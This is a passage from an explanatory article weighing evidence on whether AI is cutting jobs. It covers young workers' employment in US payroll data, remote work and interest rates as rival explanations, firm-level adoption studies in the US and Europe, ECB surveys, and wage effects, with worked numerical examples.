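A cut in hiring shrinks a young age group quickly because people keep aging out of it. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25, and each year 25 turn 26, another 20 leave and 45 join. If the firm hires 10% fewer people and dismisses nobody, it will have about 92 employees in this age group after three years. With the same 10% cut, an older group of 100, where only 15 leave or age out each year, would still have about 96.

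Any slowdown in hiring will therefore hurt young workers most, whether or not AI is the cause. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attribute young workers' difficulties to the business cycle and a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. A slowdown could also reduce the number of young workers more in AI-exposed occupations than in others. Many of these occupations require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and the number of young workers in them depends more on current hiring.

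Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. In both cases, employers hire people of more similar ages for exposed and less exposed jobs. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its figures fluctuate, so the comparison among jobs that don't require a degree is stronger evidence.

### Automating work and assisting with it

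If AI is responsible, jobs should disappear mainly where people use it to do the work rather than as an aid. The Stanford economists tested this with Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. For each occupation, they measured how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks, how often that use automates the task, and how often it assists a person. They then estimated the effects of all three together.

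Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, roughly the difference between an average occupation and a fairly highly automated one. The effect was 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 2 points for everyone older. Using AI to assist workers had no clear effect on employment among the young, but it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Newer data from Anthropic, published between September 2025 and April 2026, gave similar results.

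Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs. Higher interest rates or remote work seem unlikely to harm young people mainly in occupations where Claude automates tasks. The evidence has the weakness of all usage data, since Claude's users aren't typical workers. Occupations with the lowest scores for assistance also rarely appear in Claude conversations, so their scores are weak evidence of how AI would be used there. Dropping occupations with very little use did not change the pattern.

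They also found that in the states with the heaviest use of Claude relative to their workforce, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states with the lightest use. By region, the fall ranged from 7% in the South to 21% in the West. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but places that took up AI early may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

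Automation might affect beginners more than experienced workers because of the kind of knowledge they bring. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from watching others, such as knowing which client's figures need a second look. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Language models learn from text, so they may be able to replace much of that knowledge, while making a colleague with 20 years' experience more productive.

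To test this idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations for codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on how much formal education a job requires, and the tacit score on experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the result for experienced workers remained significant. The evidence that tacit knowledge helps older workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that codified knowledge puts young workers at risk.

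### Rival explanations

The Stanford economists repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed groups, adjusting for several other possible causes. These are the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at the firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
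| How often employers offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, offers of remote work and share of graduates | 8.0 points |

The shortfall remains clearly different from zero in the first four rows. It is only borderline significant with the adjustment for graduates, and it could be due to chance with all three adjustments.

### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that other economists have probably blamed AI for an effect of working from home. Firms hire beginners partly because they expect them to learn from colleagues and become more valuable. When a team works remotely, beginners learn more slowly and take more of senior colleagues' time to supervise, which makes experienced applicants more attractive.

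The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by exposure to AI and by how often job ads offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. The correlation between the rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

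Lambert and Schindler's data include 243 million new hires, mostly taken from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured the share of new hires in junior positions and the share of advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience. They estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately, then together in one regression. In one of their two main comparisons, the junior share of hires changed as follows for each standard deviation of exposure.

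| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

Remote work keeps most of its effect, while AI loses more than two thirds. This can happen because an estimate for one of two correlated factors also picks up part of the other's effect:

separate estimate = own effect + r × the other factor's effect

Here r is the correlation between the two factors, and a value of about 0.66 fits the published figures. For AI, this gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42), or about −1.35, which is almost exactly the separate estimate. About 70% of the apparent effect of AI would then be due to remote work. In many of Lambert and Schindler's other comparisons, the remaining effect of AI was too small to distinguish from zero, and for job advertisements it changed sign.

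Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later moved away from junior workers by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than firms with a similar mix of occupations that had not advertised such jobs.

The University of Warwick's publicity for the study, headlined *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, goes too far in ruling out AI. Lambert and Schindler write that AI may still have strong effects on the labour market and that their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. That balance can shift because firms hire more senior people, even if they hire as many juniors as before.

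As the earlier table shows, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap in the ADP data by less than three points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap in occupations that are hard to do from home. Those more exposed to AI include bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because of their data, and possibly because one identifies juniors by position and the other by age.

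Part of the disagreement concerns measurement. Lambert and Schindler's remote-work score is based on what employers offered, while their AI score is based on a language model's estimates of what AI could do. When two factors matter equally, a regression tends to show a larger effect for the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. But they had no comparable data on which firms had adopted AI. The Stanford economists also cite some evidence that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, AI could account for part of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work.

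Remote work probably explains some of the decline in junior hiring. It is a less convincing explanation for why the Stanford gap has widened since mid-2025, because Lambert and Schindler themselves say remote work became permanent in 2022 and 2023.

### Interest rates and the technology slump

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out. Some economists, including Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), have proposed that this explains young people's difficulties. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and a firm that needs to save money can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss staff.

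Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates, and the gap barely changed. Occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little to do with language models. The gap also kept widening after interest rates began to fall.

The adjustment may be incomplete, as they acknowledge. The sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the increases of 2022 affected software companies and consultancies, many of which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

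The end of that hiring boom is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap persists outside the technology sector. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference to the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. This also makes the 2022 change in the tax treatment of research costs an unlikely explanation, since it mainly affected firms that develop software.

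### Education

Adjusting for education reduces the gap more than any other adjustment. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing graduate jobs with non-graduate jobs. If something other than AI has reduced demand for young graduates, it will look like an effect of AI. The pandemic is one possibility, because it disrupted part of the schooling or university education of people who were 22 to 25 in 2026.

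But adjusting for education could also remove part of a real effect. If AI replaces knowledge that people acquire at university, occupations with many graduates will lose entry-level jobs because of AI, and the adjustment will attribute those losses to education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the figures with and without the adjustment, 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range. In their sample of firms with records since 2021, the adjustment reduces the gap more, from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

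The results differ between graduate and non-graduate occupations. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. This suggests a problem common to graduates, but nearly all these occupations have some exposure to AI, so there are few unexposed ones to compare them with. In occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, employment of workers up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, which is hard to explain by graduates being poorly prepared.

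### Trends from before ChatGPT

A gap in young people's employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI had already opened and closed before ChatGPT was released. Early in the pandemic, their employment held up much better in exposed occupations, many of which they could do from home. By mid-2020, these occupations were about 13 points ahead of the least exposed ones, relative to 2018 and 2019. That lead then shrank and was gone by November 2022.

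Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a correction after the pandemic boom, it should have stopped there. Instead, exposed occupations fell a further 17 points behind. But the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations lost about 13 points in the two and a half years before the release and 17 points in the three and a half years after it, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods. The correction may have ended just as AI began to have an effect, or a single long-running cause may explain the whole decline, as Frank and colleagues' evidence from unemployment claims might suggest.

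### How far the ADP results apply to the whole country

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group grew 13 points less than in the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in the Census survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so the estimate is consistent with no gap.

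The gap was similar in both sources for professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. The results differ for education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations fell 7 points behind the least exposed ones in the ADP data but grew 24.5 points faster in the Census survey. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's new method for estimating immigration, which changed the survey's weights in 2024. Without weights, the survey's overall gap rises to nearly 5 points, still well below ADP's.

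Young people may also have found work at firms outside the sample. ADP's clients are mostly large, and the main analysis includes no firms founded after January 2021. If start-ups and other small employers hired those whom large companies turned away, the ADP figures would overstate the national job loss among young programmers.

The calculation behind the earlier headlines of 13% and 16% has another weakness. It compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company doesn't look like an effect of AI. In the new version, the results still point to a decline for young workers, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed noticeably when the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team concedes that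 this raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and how well the results apply elsewhere. The 19% figure is a simple comparison of growth rates, so it avoids this problem but doesn't adjust for anything.

### Checks from other records

US government records support the basic pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau data that link employers to their workers and cover far more firms than ADP does. The data lack occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state by their exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline appeared in most sectors and came mostly from reduced hiring.

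The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate is a share of the young workers employed, and there were fewer of them. A firm that used to employ 100 young workers and hire 30 a year has about the same hiring rate if it now employs 88 and hires 26.

Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, more than the ADP comparison suggests. There are also some signs of trends that began around the start of the pandemic. It is also puzzling that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Some may have stopped recruiting in anticipation, but another cause that arrived at the same time could also have produced an immediate fall.

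French records show a similar slowdown in both hiring and departures. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. By March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 was down 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, so the number of young people employed in the most exposed occupations will have fallen by much less than 28%, if it fell at all. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other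 firms.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In Norway, Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated small declines for young workers that they could not distinguish from zero. They then repeated the calculation as if generative AI had arrived earlier. For most age groups, the false date produced a larger effect than the real one, so at least part of the apparent decline after 2022 probably continued an earlier trend.

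## What studies of firms show in the United States and Europe

The ECB study compares occupations without showing which employers used AI. Its figures combine clerks at banks that run hundreds of AI systems with clerks at building contractors that have none. Studies of firms can compare employers that adopted AI with those that did not.

Moder and Pommer cite three studies of firms, one American and two European. Adopters did not cut staff on average in any of them, and in two the heaviest adopters were growing faster or hiring more often than other firms. A firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, which then needs fewer workers, so these findings do not show that AI creates jobs overall.

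### American companies that built their own AI

Few companies publish a list of what they use AI for, but the employees who build it often describe it on LinkedIn. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used these descriptions to study publicly traded companies from 2014 to 2023. They searched the profiles for AI-related terms and had a language model extract what each person had built. One JPMorgan employee, for example, described an application that forecasts risk and fraud in lending. The search found more than a million applications across about 500,000 positions. The researchers based their measure of a company's AI adoption each year on how many applications its employees were working on.

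This method misses companies that buy AI from outside, which is a bigger problem now that any office can subscribe to a chatbot. It seems to work well for the years it covers. When Hampole and colleagues grouped firms by sector and size, the adoption rates they estimated had a correlation of 0.9 with those in a Census Bureau survey.

The researchers then compared the applications with about 20,000 work tasks from the Labor Department's occupational database. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. A task counts as exposed to an application if their descriptions are among the most similar 5% of pairs. Exposure differs between employers because they use AI for different purposes. Accountants are among the most exposed workers at JPMorgan, where much of the AI detects fraud. Purchasing managers are among the most exposed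 at Walmart, where much of it forecasts demand and sets prices.

A high exposure score could mean that AI helps with a task or that it replaces the person doing it. To distinguish the two, Hampole and colleagues looked at the skills companies asked for in job advertisements. They compared tasks within the same occupation at the same company. JPMorgan's analysts, for example, both model fraud and talk to clients. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over five years. The effect is small, but it suggests AI was replacing people in those tasks.

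### Losing a task without losing the job

Someone who no longer has to file expense reports can spend the time on other work. Someone whose every task is partly automated has nowhere to move. Hampole and colleagues capture this difference with two numbers for each occupation at each company:

mean exposure = Σ(w × x)

concentration = Σ(w × (x − mean exposure)²)

Here x is the share of the company's AI applications that a task is exposed to, and w is the task's weight, or importance, in the occupation. The weights add up to 1. Both numbers are then scaled up for companies with more AI applications. The invented occupations below each have four equally important tasks.

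| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the four tasks | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Mean exposure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Concentration | 0 | 0.12 |

An index based on averages would give the two occupations the same score. In the model Hampole and colleagues use, B should lose fewer jobs than A and might even gain some, because its workers can concentrate on the three tasks AI doesn't affect.

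This is hard to test because companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways. Hampole and colleagues needed a factor that made adoption easier for some companies but was unrelated to their prospects. They used the universities from which each company hired between 2005 and 2009, before modern AI spread. BNY Mellon and State Street, for example, are in similar lines of banking, but BNY Mellon hired mostly from universities in and around Pennsylvania and New York, while State Street hired mostly from those in New England. If one set of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank with ties to them could recruit those specialists more easily. The estimates rely only on differences in adoption that these hiring ties predict, a method economists call instrumental variables.

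When an occupation's mean exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the company's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. The two usually rise together, and an occupation one standard deviation higher on both would lose roughly half as much as its mean exposure alone suggests.

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption also raised companies' revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and their employment growth by 6.8 points. This is the productivity effect within a single company, and it can offset the loss of exposed jobs, as in this invented example of two firms.

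| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter, exposed jobs | 60 | 64 |
| Adopter, other jobs | 40 | 46 |
| Non-adopter, exposed jobs | 20 | 18 |
| Non-adopter, other jobs | 80 | 72 |
| Both firms, exposed jobs | 80 | 82 |
| Both firms, other jobs | 120 | 118 |

At the firm that adopts AI, the share of jobs that are exposed falls from 60% to 58%. Across the two firms combined, it rises from 40% to 41%, because the firm that employs most of the exposed workers is the one growing.

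Hampole and colleagues found much the same pattern. Exposure was highest in jobs near the 90th percentile of pay. Relative to the lowest-paid jobs, these jobs declined by about 3% within companies over five years but grew slightly across all companies, because well-paid people tend to work for the companies that adopt AI.

Business and financial occupations lost 2.2% relative to the average, and architects and engineers 1.3%. AI could do little of the work in food preparation and serving, but those occupations lost 4.6% because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly. Legal occupations, which had little exposure to the AI of the time, gained 7.6%. That AI mostly made predictions from data, whereas language models can read and draft contracts, so the same calculation for 2026 could give a very different result for lawyers.

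These results can be consistent with the ECB study's finding that high-risk jobs lost ground nationally, because the two studies rank different workers highest and cover different periods. The ECB's adjustment for complementarity moves many managers and professionals down its ranking and leaves clerical workers near the top. The study by Hampole and colleagues stops in 2023 and captures very little generative AI, while the ECB's comparison runs to 2025.

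Their estimates by occupation also leave out computer and mathematical jobs, because many people in those jobs build or maintain the AI. This excludes programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to language models. In the remaining occupations, AI accounts for only about 14% to 16% of the variation in employment growth, so most of the change in the mix of jobs had other causes.

### European firms and their American peers

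The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published one of the two European studies in January 2026. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses the European Investment Bank's annual survey of non-financial firms, about 12,000 in the European Union and 800 in the United States, and matches their answers to their accounts. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses big data analytics and AI, which covers much more than chatbots. By this measure, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

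To isolate AI's effect, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector and with similar investment, innovation, management and use of outside finance. They then used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's adoption. A German machinery maker might buy AI because it has a lot of orders, but those orders shouldn't affect whether similar American firms adopt AI. If many of those American firms have adopted it, that is probably because AI is useful in that kind of business.

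Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raised labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4%, and they found no adverse effect on employment. On average, adopters kept their staff and produced more, rather than producing the same output with 3.8% fewer people. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to "capital deepening", meaning that each worker had more equipment, software or other capital to work with. Wages at these firms were also higher. Medium-sized and large firms made most of the productivity gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) describes the longer-term effects as uncertain.

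Evidence on productivity is less consistent than evidence on jobs. A study covered in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found no statistically significant overall difference in productivity between firms that use AI and firms that don't, although adopters in technology sectors were more likely to report an improvement. It also found no evidence of job losses linked to adoption.

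### What "4% more likely" to hire means

The other European study comes from the ECB itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 4 March post on the bank's blog, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) analysed its survey of about 5,000 euro area firms on their access to finance. Two thirds of the firms said their employees used AI, while only a quarter invested in it. Using AI made no significant difference to whether a firm was adding or cutting staff, but firms that used it heavily were "about 4% more likely to take on additional staff".

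The 4% is the difference between heavy users and similar firms in the probability that their workforce had grown. Lebastard and Sondermann recorded only whether a firm's workforce had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, so the figure does not mean that heavy users had 4% more jobs or hired 4% more people. If 20 of every 100 similar firms expanded, about 24 of every 100 heavy users would have expanded. For firms that invested in AI, the difference was nearly 2 in every 100.

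A firm that goes from 8 employees to 9 counts as much in this calculation as one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500. The effect also comes entirely from small firms. If each of the 100 heavy users has eight employees, and the four additional firms that expand each hire one person, total employment at the 100 firms rises from 800 to 804, or 0.5%.

Firms that used AI for research, development and innovation were behind the growth in employment, while those that used it to reduce labour costs were less likely to hire and more likely to lay people off. Only 15% of firms using AI, or about one in ten of all firms surveyed, gave labour costs as a reason. Lebastard and Sondermann conclude that this is too few to offset the positive effect at other firms.

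Their conclusion is about firms, and a count of jobs could show a different result. If 85 firms each hire one person and 15 each dismiss ten, most firms are growing but there are 65 fewer jobs overall. The neutral result for large firms makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the cuts at the cost-cutting firms. A firm that sets out to save on wages may already be in trouble, and might have dismissed people anyway. eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now* nevertheless presents the cuts as a warning of what could happen as the technology matures.

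### Would employment grow if every firm adopted AI?

Firms may adopt AI because they are growing, which complicates each of these studies. Lebastard and Sondermann have the weakest protection against this problem because they compare firms at roughly one point in time. They adjust for turnover, profits, investment and the firm's outlook, which removes the most obvious differences between thriving and struggling firms. This adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect if AI raised turnover. It can't account for anything the survey doesn't measure, such as an ambitious new manager who both buys AI and hires people.

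The university ties used by Hampole and colleagues offer better protection against the possibility that growing companies were the first to adopt AI. The estimated effect on growth became about 30% larger when the researchers relied on those ties, whereas it should have shrunk if growing companies had adopted first. The likely reason is that adopters were mostly big, profitable companies, which tend to grow more slowly than small ones. A company with ties to Stanford or MIT may also be better run in other ways, so Hampole and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 companies that employed the most, and the high-tech sector. The effects became slightly smaller but remained significant.

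The method used by Aldasoro and colleagues is open to a different objection. If makers of medical devices are thriving in both the United States and Europe, the same boom will give the American firms money to spend on AI and lead the European ones to hire. Adjusting for sector and year removes some of this shared effect. The American sample is also small. Its 800 firms are spread across many sectors and sizes, so few of them closely match any given European firm.

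None of the three designs accounts for business that adopters take from rivals. In the two-firm example, the adopter grows by 10% and the other firm shrinks by 10%, so comparing them shows a 20-point advantage for adopting AI, although total employment is 200 before and after. The comparison would still be misleading about the total even if a coin toss had decided which firm got the technology. Hampole and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not measure AI's effect on overall employment, because they adjust for everything that affected all companies in a given year.

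| Study | Protection against growing firms adopting first | Accounts for losses at rivals? | Measure of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues | Old ties to universities | No | Actual change over five years |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Adoption by American peers | No | Actual level, short term |
| Lebastard and Sondermann | Adjustment for turnover, profits and outlook | No | Reported direction of change, and expectations for the next year |

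To include the rivals, researchers have to compare whole markets, such as the same industry in different states. Tucker's study of young workers, described in the previous section, does this with US government records. Its industry totals include firms that lost customers and firms that won them, and they show young people's employment falling in the most exposed industries. However, the study ranks industries by exposure and doesn't show which firms adopted AI. A study that combined adoption records with market-wide totals would come closer to answering the question, though it would still miss customers who switch from one industry to another.

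Firms' plans are weaker evidence than any of these outcomes because they depend on guesses about technology and demand, which may be wrong. Lebastard and Sondermann found that firms planning to invest in AI were more likely to expect to add staff over the following year. In an ifo Institute survey of companies in Germany, over a quarter expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*. Both expectations could prove right if firms first hire people to introduce AI and later need fewer people to do the work. Checking them would require counting the same firms' employees later.

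Even accurate European results may not apply to the United States. Lebastard and Sondermann caution that the two economies differ in how much firms have invested in AI, when they adopted it, and how widely. Moder and Pommer cite the European findings as initial evidence for the EU, but those findings can't explain the American 15-point gap.

### What the ECB has said since

The ECB has continued to publish on AI and work, mostly using surveys of people instead of firms. On 26 August 2026, its blog published *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026), which covers what workers say about AI. The share of workers using AI in their jobs doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*.

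Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the median user said they saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it. If each of them saved 7.7%, the total would be about 3.8% of all working time. The true average could be higher because a few users reported very large savings. The researchers warned against treating the three hours as a measure of economy-wide productivity.

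Time savings don't translate directly into fewer jobs either. If 13 people each save three hours a week, they free up 39 hours, about one full-time job. An employer could then hire one person fewer, but the savings are spread across 13 people, who may use the time to do more work, do it better or go home earlier.

The ECB published a speech, *AI adoption in Europe* (2026), on 30 October. A few days later, Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026) reported that Philip Lane, a member of the bank's executive board, had told an event in the United States that AI adoption was "reshaping the euro area economy". Lane's phrase is not evidence that jobs in Europe have moved between occupations as the June study describes, because changes in investment, trade or productivity can also reshape an economy.

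The ECB's *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026), published on 27 November, uses the bank's Consumer Expectations Survey to examine what people expect from AI. More consumers thought that AI would lead to job losses than thought it would bring higher incomes or better job opportunities, according to the Greek news site iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that among respondents who use AI at work, 56% said they got more done and 47% said the quality of their work was better. Those who did not get more done most often blamed the time it takes to check and correct AI's answers.

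These fears are a poor forecast of employment, since workers have no special knowledge of what employers will do. But they could still reduce employment indirectly, because people who expect to lose their jobs may save more and spend less. Shops and restaurants would then need fewer staff, whether or not AI had replaced anyone. According to iefimerida, such expectations are already influencing how much households spend and save.

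ECB policymaker Boris Vujčić said in a speech published on 4 December that broad adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth over the next decade, and about half as much if adoption is slower, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). After ten years at the higher pace, the same number of workers would produce 3% to 4% more than they otherwise would. Whether employers keep that many workers depends on how much more their customers buy.

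### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some employers have publicly cited AI as a reason for job cuts. Lebastard and Sondermann mention reports of thousands of cuts at American companies such as Amazon and Target, and eNCA also names the German insurer Allianz. Such announcements attract more attention than statistical studies, but the cuts are small compared with the ordinary turnover of the US labour market.

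In normal times, American employers lay off roughly 1% of workers each month, which for 150 million workers is 18 million layoffs a year. If companies attributed 100,000 of those layoffs to AI, that would be about 0.6% of the total. The 500,000 a year in the earlier example of gradual displacement would be less than 3%.

Such a percentage would be only a rough guide even with a complete list of announcements. Companies announce plans that they don't always carry out. These plans sometimes cover worldwide operations and several years. The official figures count layoffs that have happened in the United States, including those at small firms that never issue a press release.

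Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. A chief executive who says AI has made jobs unnecessary sounds more in command than one who admits to overhiring during the pandemic, and investors may react better to the AI explanation. Other companies cut their payroll to help pay for data centres. In those cases AI is a real reason for the layoffs, even though it isn't doing the work of the people who left.

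Other employers will understate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming a "restructuring" avoids bad publicity and arguments with the remaining staff. Some may not know that AI is responsible. A translation agency whose clients have switched to a chatbot sees only that orders are falling, and will probably blame weak demand when it lets people go. An employer that stops replacing clerks who leave has no layoffs to explain, although reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers in the American payroll records.

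## What pay data show

Employers can also use AI to save money without cutting staff, by giving smaller raises or offering new recruits less. To check for this, Moder and Pommer applied the regression they had used for job counts to the median hourly wage in each occupation. They found that AI substitution risk had "no significant impact on wage growth since 2019".

They warn that "income effects may be more pronounced" as the labour market adjusts and AI tools improve, but they support this only with a footnote about a study of freelancers. In the abstract, which the ECB (2026) published on Pommer's staff page, they make a stronger claim than their result supports, dropping the words "yet" and "significant" and writing that the gap in employment growth "has not translated into wage disparities".

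### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

An estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level when its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Moder and Pommer show this interval as a shaded band in a chart, but they don't state its limits or the estimate in the text. Their wording would fit either of these invented results.

| Estimated difference in pay growth | 95% confidence interval | Largest shortfall in the interval |
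|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points | −1.5 to +0.5 | 1.5 points |
| −4 points | −9 to +1 | 9 points |

The first result would be good evidence that AI had made little difference to relative pay, but the second would not settle the question. For someone earning $30 an hour, 4% is $1.20 an hour, or about $2,500 a year in a full-time job.

### Why jobs can disappear while pay holds steady

Wages adjust slowly. A firm can stop hiring at once, but cutting the pay of existing staff causes resentment and may drive away the best of them. Most employers would rather give smaller raises, so a large change in pay takes years.

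Median pay can also rise because of who leaves. Suppose a design studio employs five people. The most junior one leaves, and the owner uses AI instead of hiring a replacement. The last column shows what happens if the owner also cuts everyone else's pay by 5%.

| | Before | Junior not replaced | Junior not replaced, pay cut by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | $22 | – | – |
| Designer 2 | $26 | $26 | $24.70 |
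| Designer 3 | $32 | $32 | $30.40 |
| Designer 4 | $38 | $38 | $36.10 |
| Designer 5 | $46 | $46 | $43.70 |
| Median hourly wage | $32 | $35 | $33.25 |

The median rises by 9% although nobody got a raise. Even after the pay cut, it is 4% higher than before. Something similar happened to average pay across the United States in 2020. Wage growth jumped at the start of the pandemic because employers let lower-paid workers go, and the spike reversed a year later (Calculated Risk, 2025).

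Supply matters too. Let D be the percentage change in the number of workers employers want at the current wage, and S the percentage change in the number of people willing to do the work at that wage. Let η (eta) measure how strongly employers respond to a change in pay, and ε (epsilon) how strongly workers do. Then, approximately:

change in pay = (D − S) / (ε + η)

change in employment = (εD + ηS) / (ε + η)

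The table uses invented values, with η = 1 throughout.

| | D | S | ε | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers want fewer workers | −15% | 0% | 1 | −7.5% | −7.5% |
| The same, but workers change occupation easily | −15% | 0% | 4 | −12% | −3% |
| Fewer people also want the work | −15% | −15% | 1 | −15% | 0% |
| Only the supply of workers falls | 0% | −15% | 1 | −7.5% | +7.5% |

The second row may be the most relevant to a reallocation of jobs. If clerks can easily find other work, employers can't pay them much less without losing them, so employment adjusts more than pay. In the third row, pay doesn't change, perhaps because older clerks are retiring and students are avoiding the occupation. Moder and Pommer acknowledge in a footnote that their method can't separate supply from demand.

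Pay in different high-risk occupations may also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson compared two clerical jobs that computers have changed over the past 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports this comparison in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) ("AI hasn't taken your job yet, but it is already hitting your wallet"), which summarises a CNBC article.

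Autor and Thompson argue that the effect depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. Automating the easy tasks means employers need fewer people, but those who remain do harder work and earn more. Automating the difficult tasks allows more people to do the job, so its pay falls. Both kinds of clerk could well be in the ECB study's high-risk group, where the gains of one would hide the losses of the other.

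### Base pay in the ADP records

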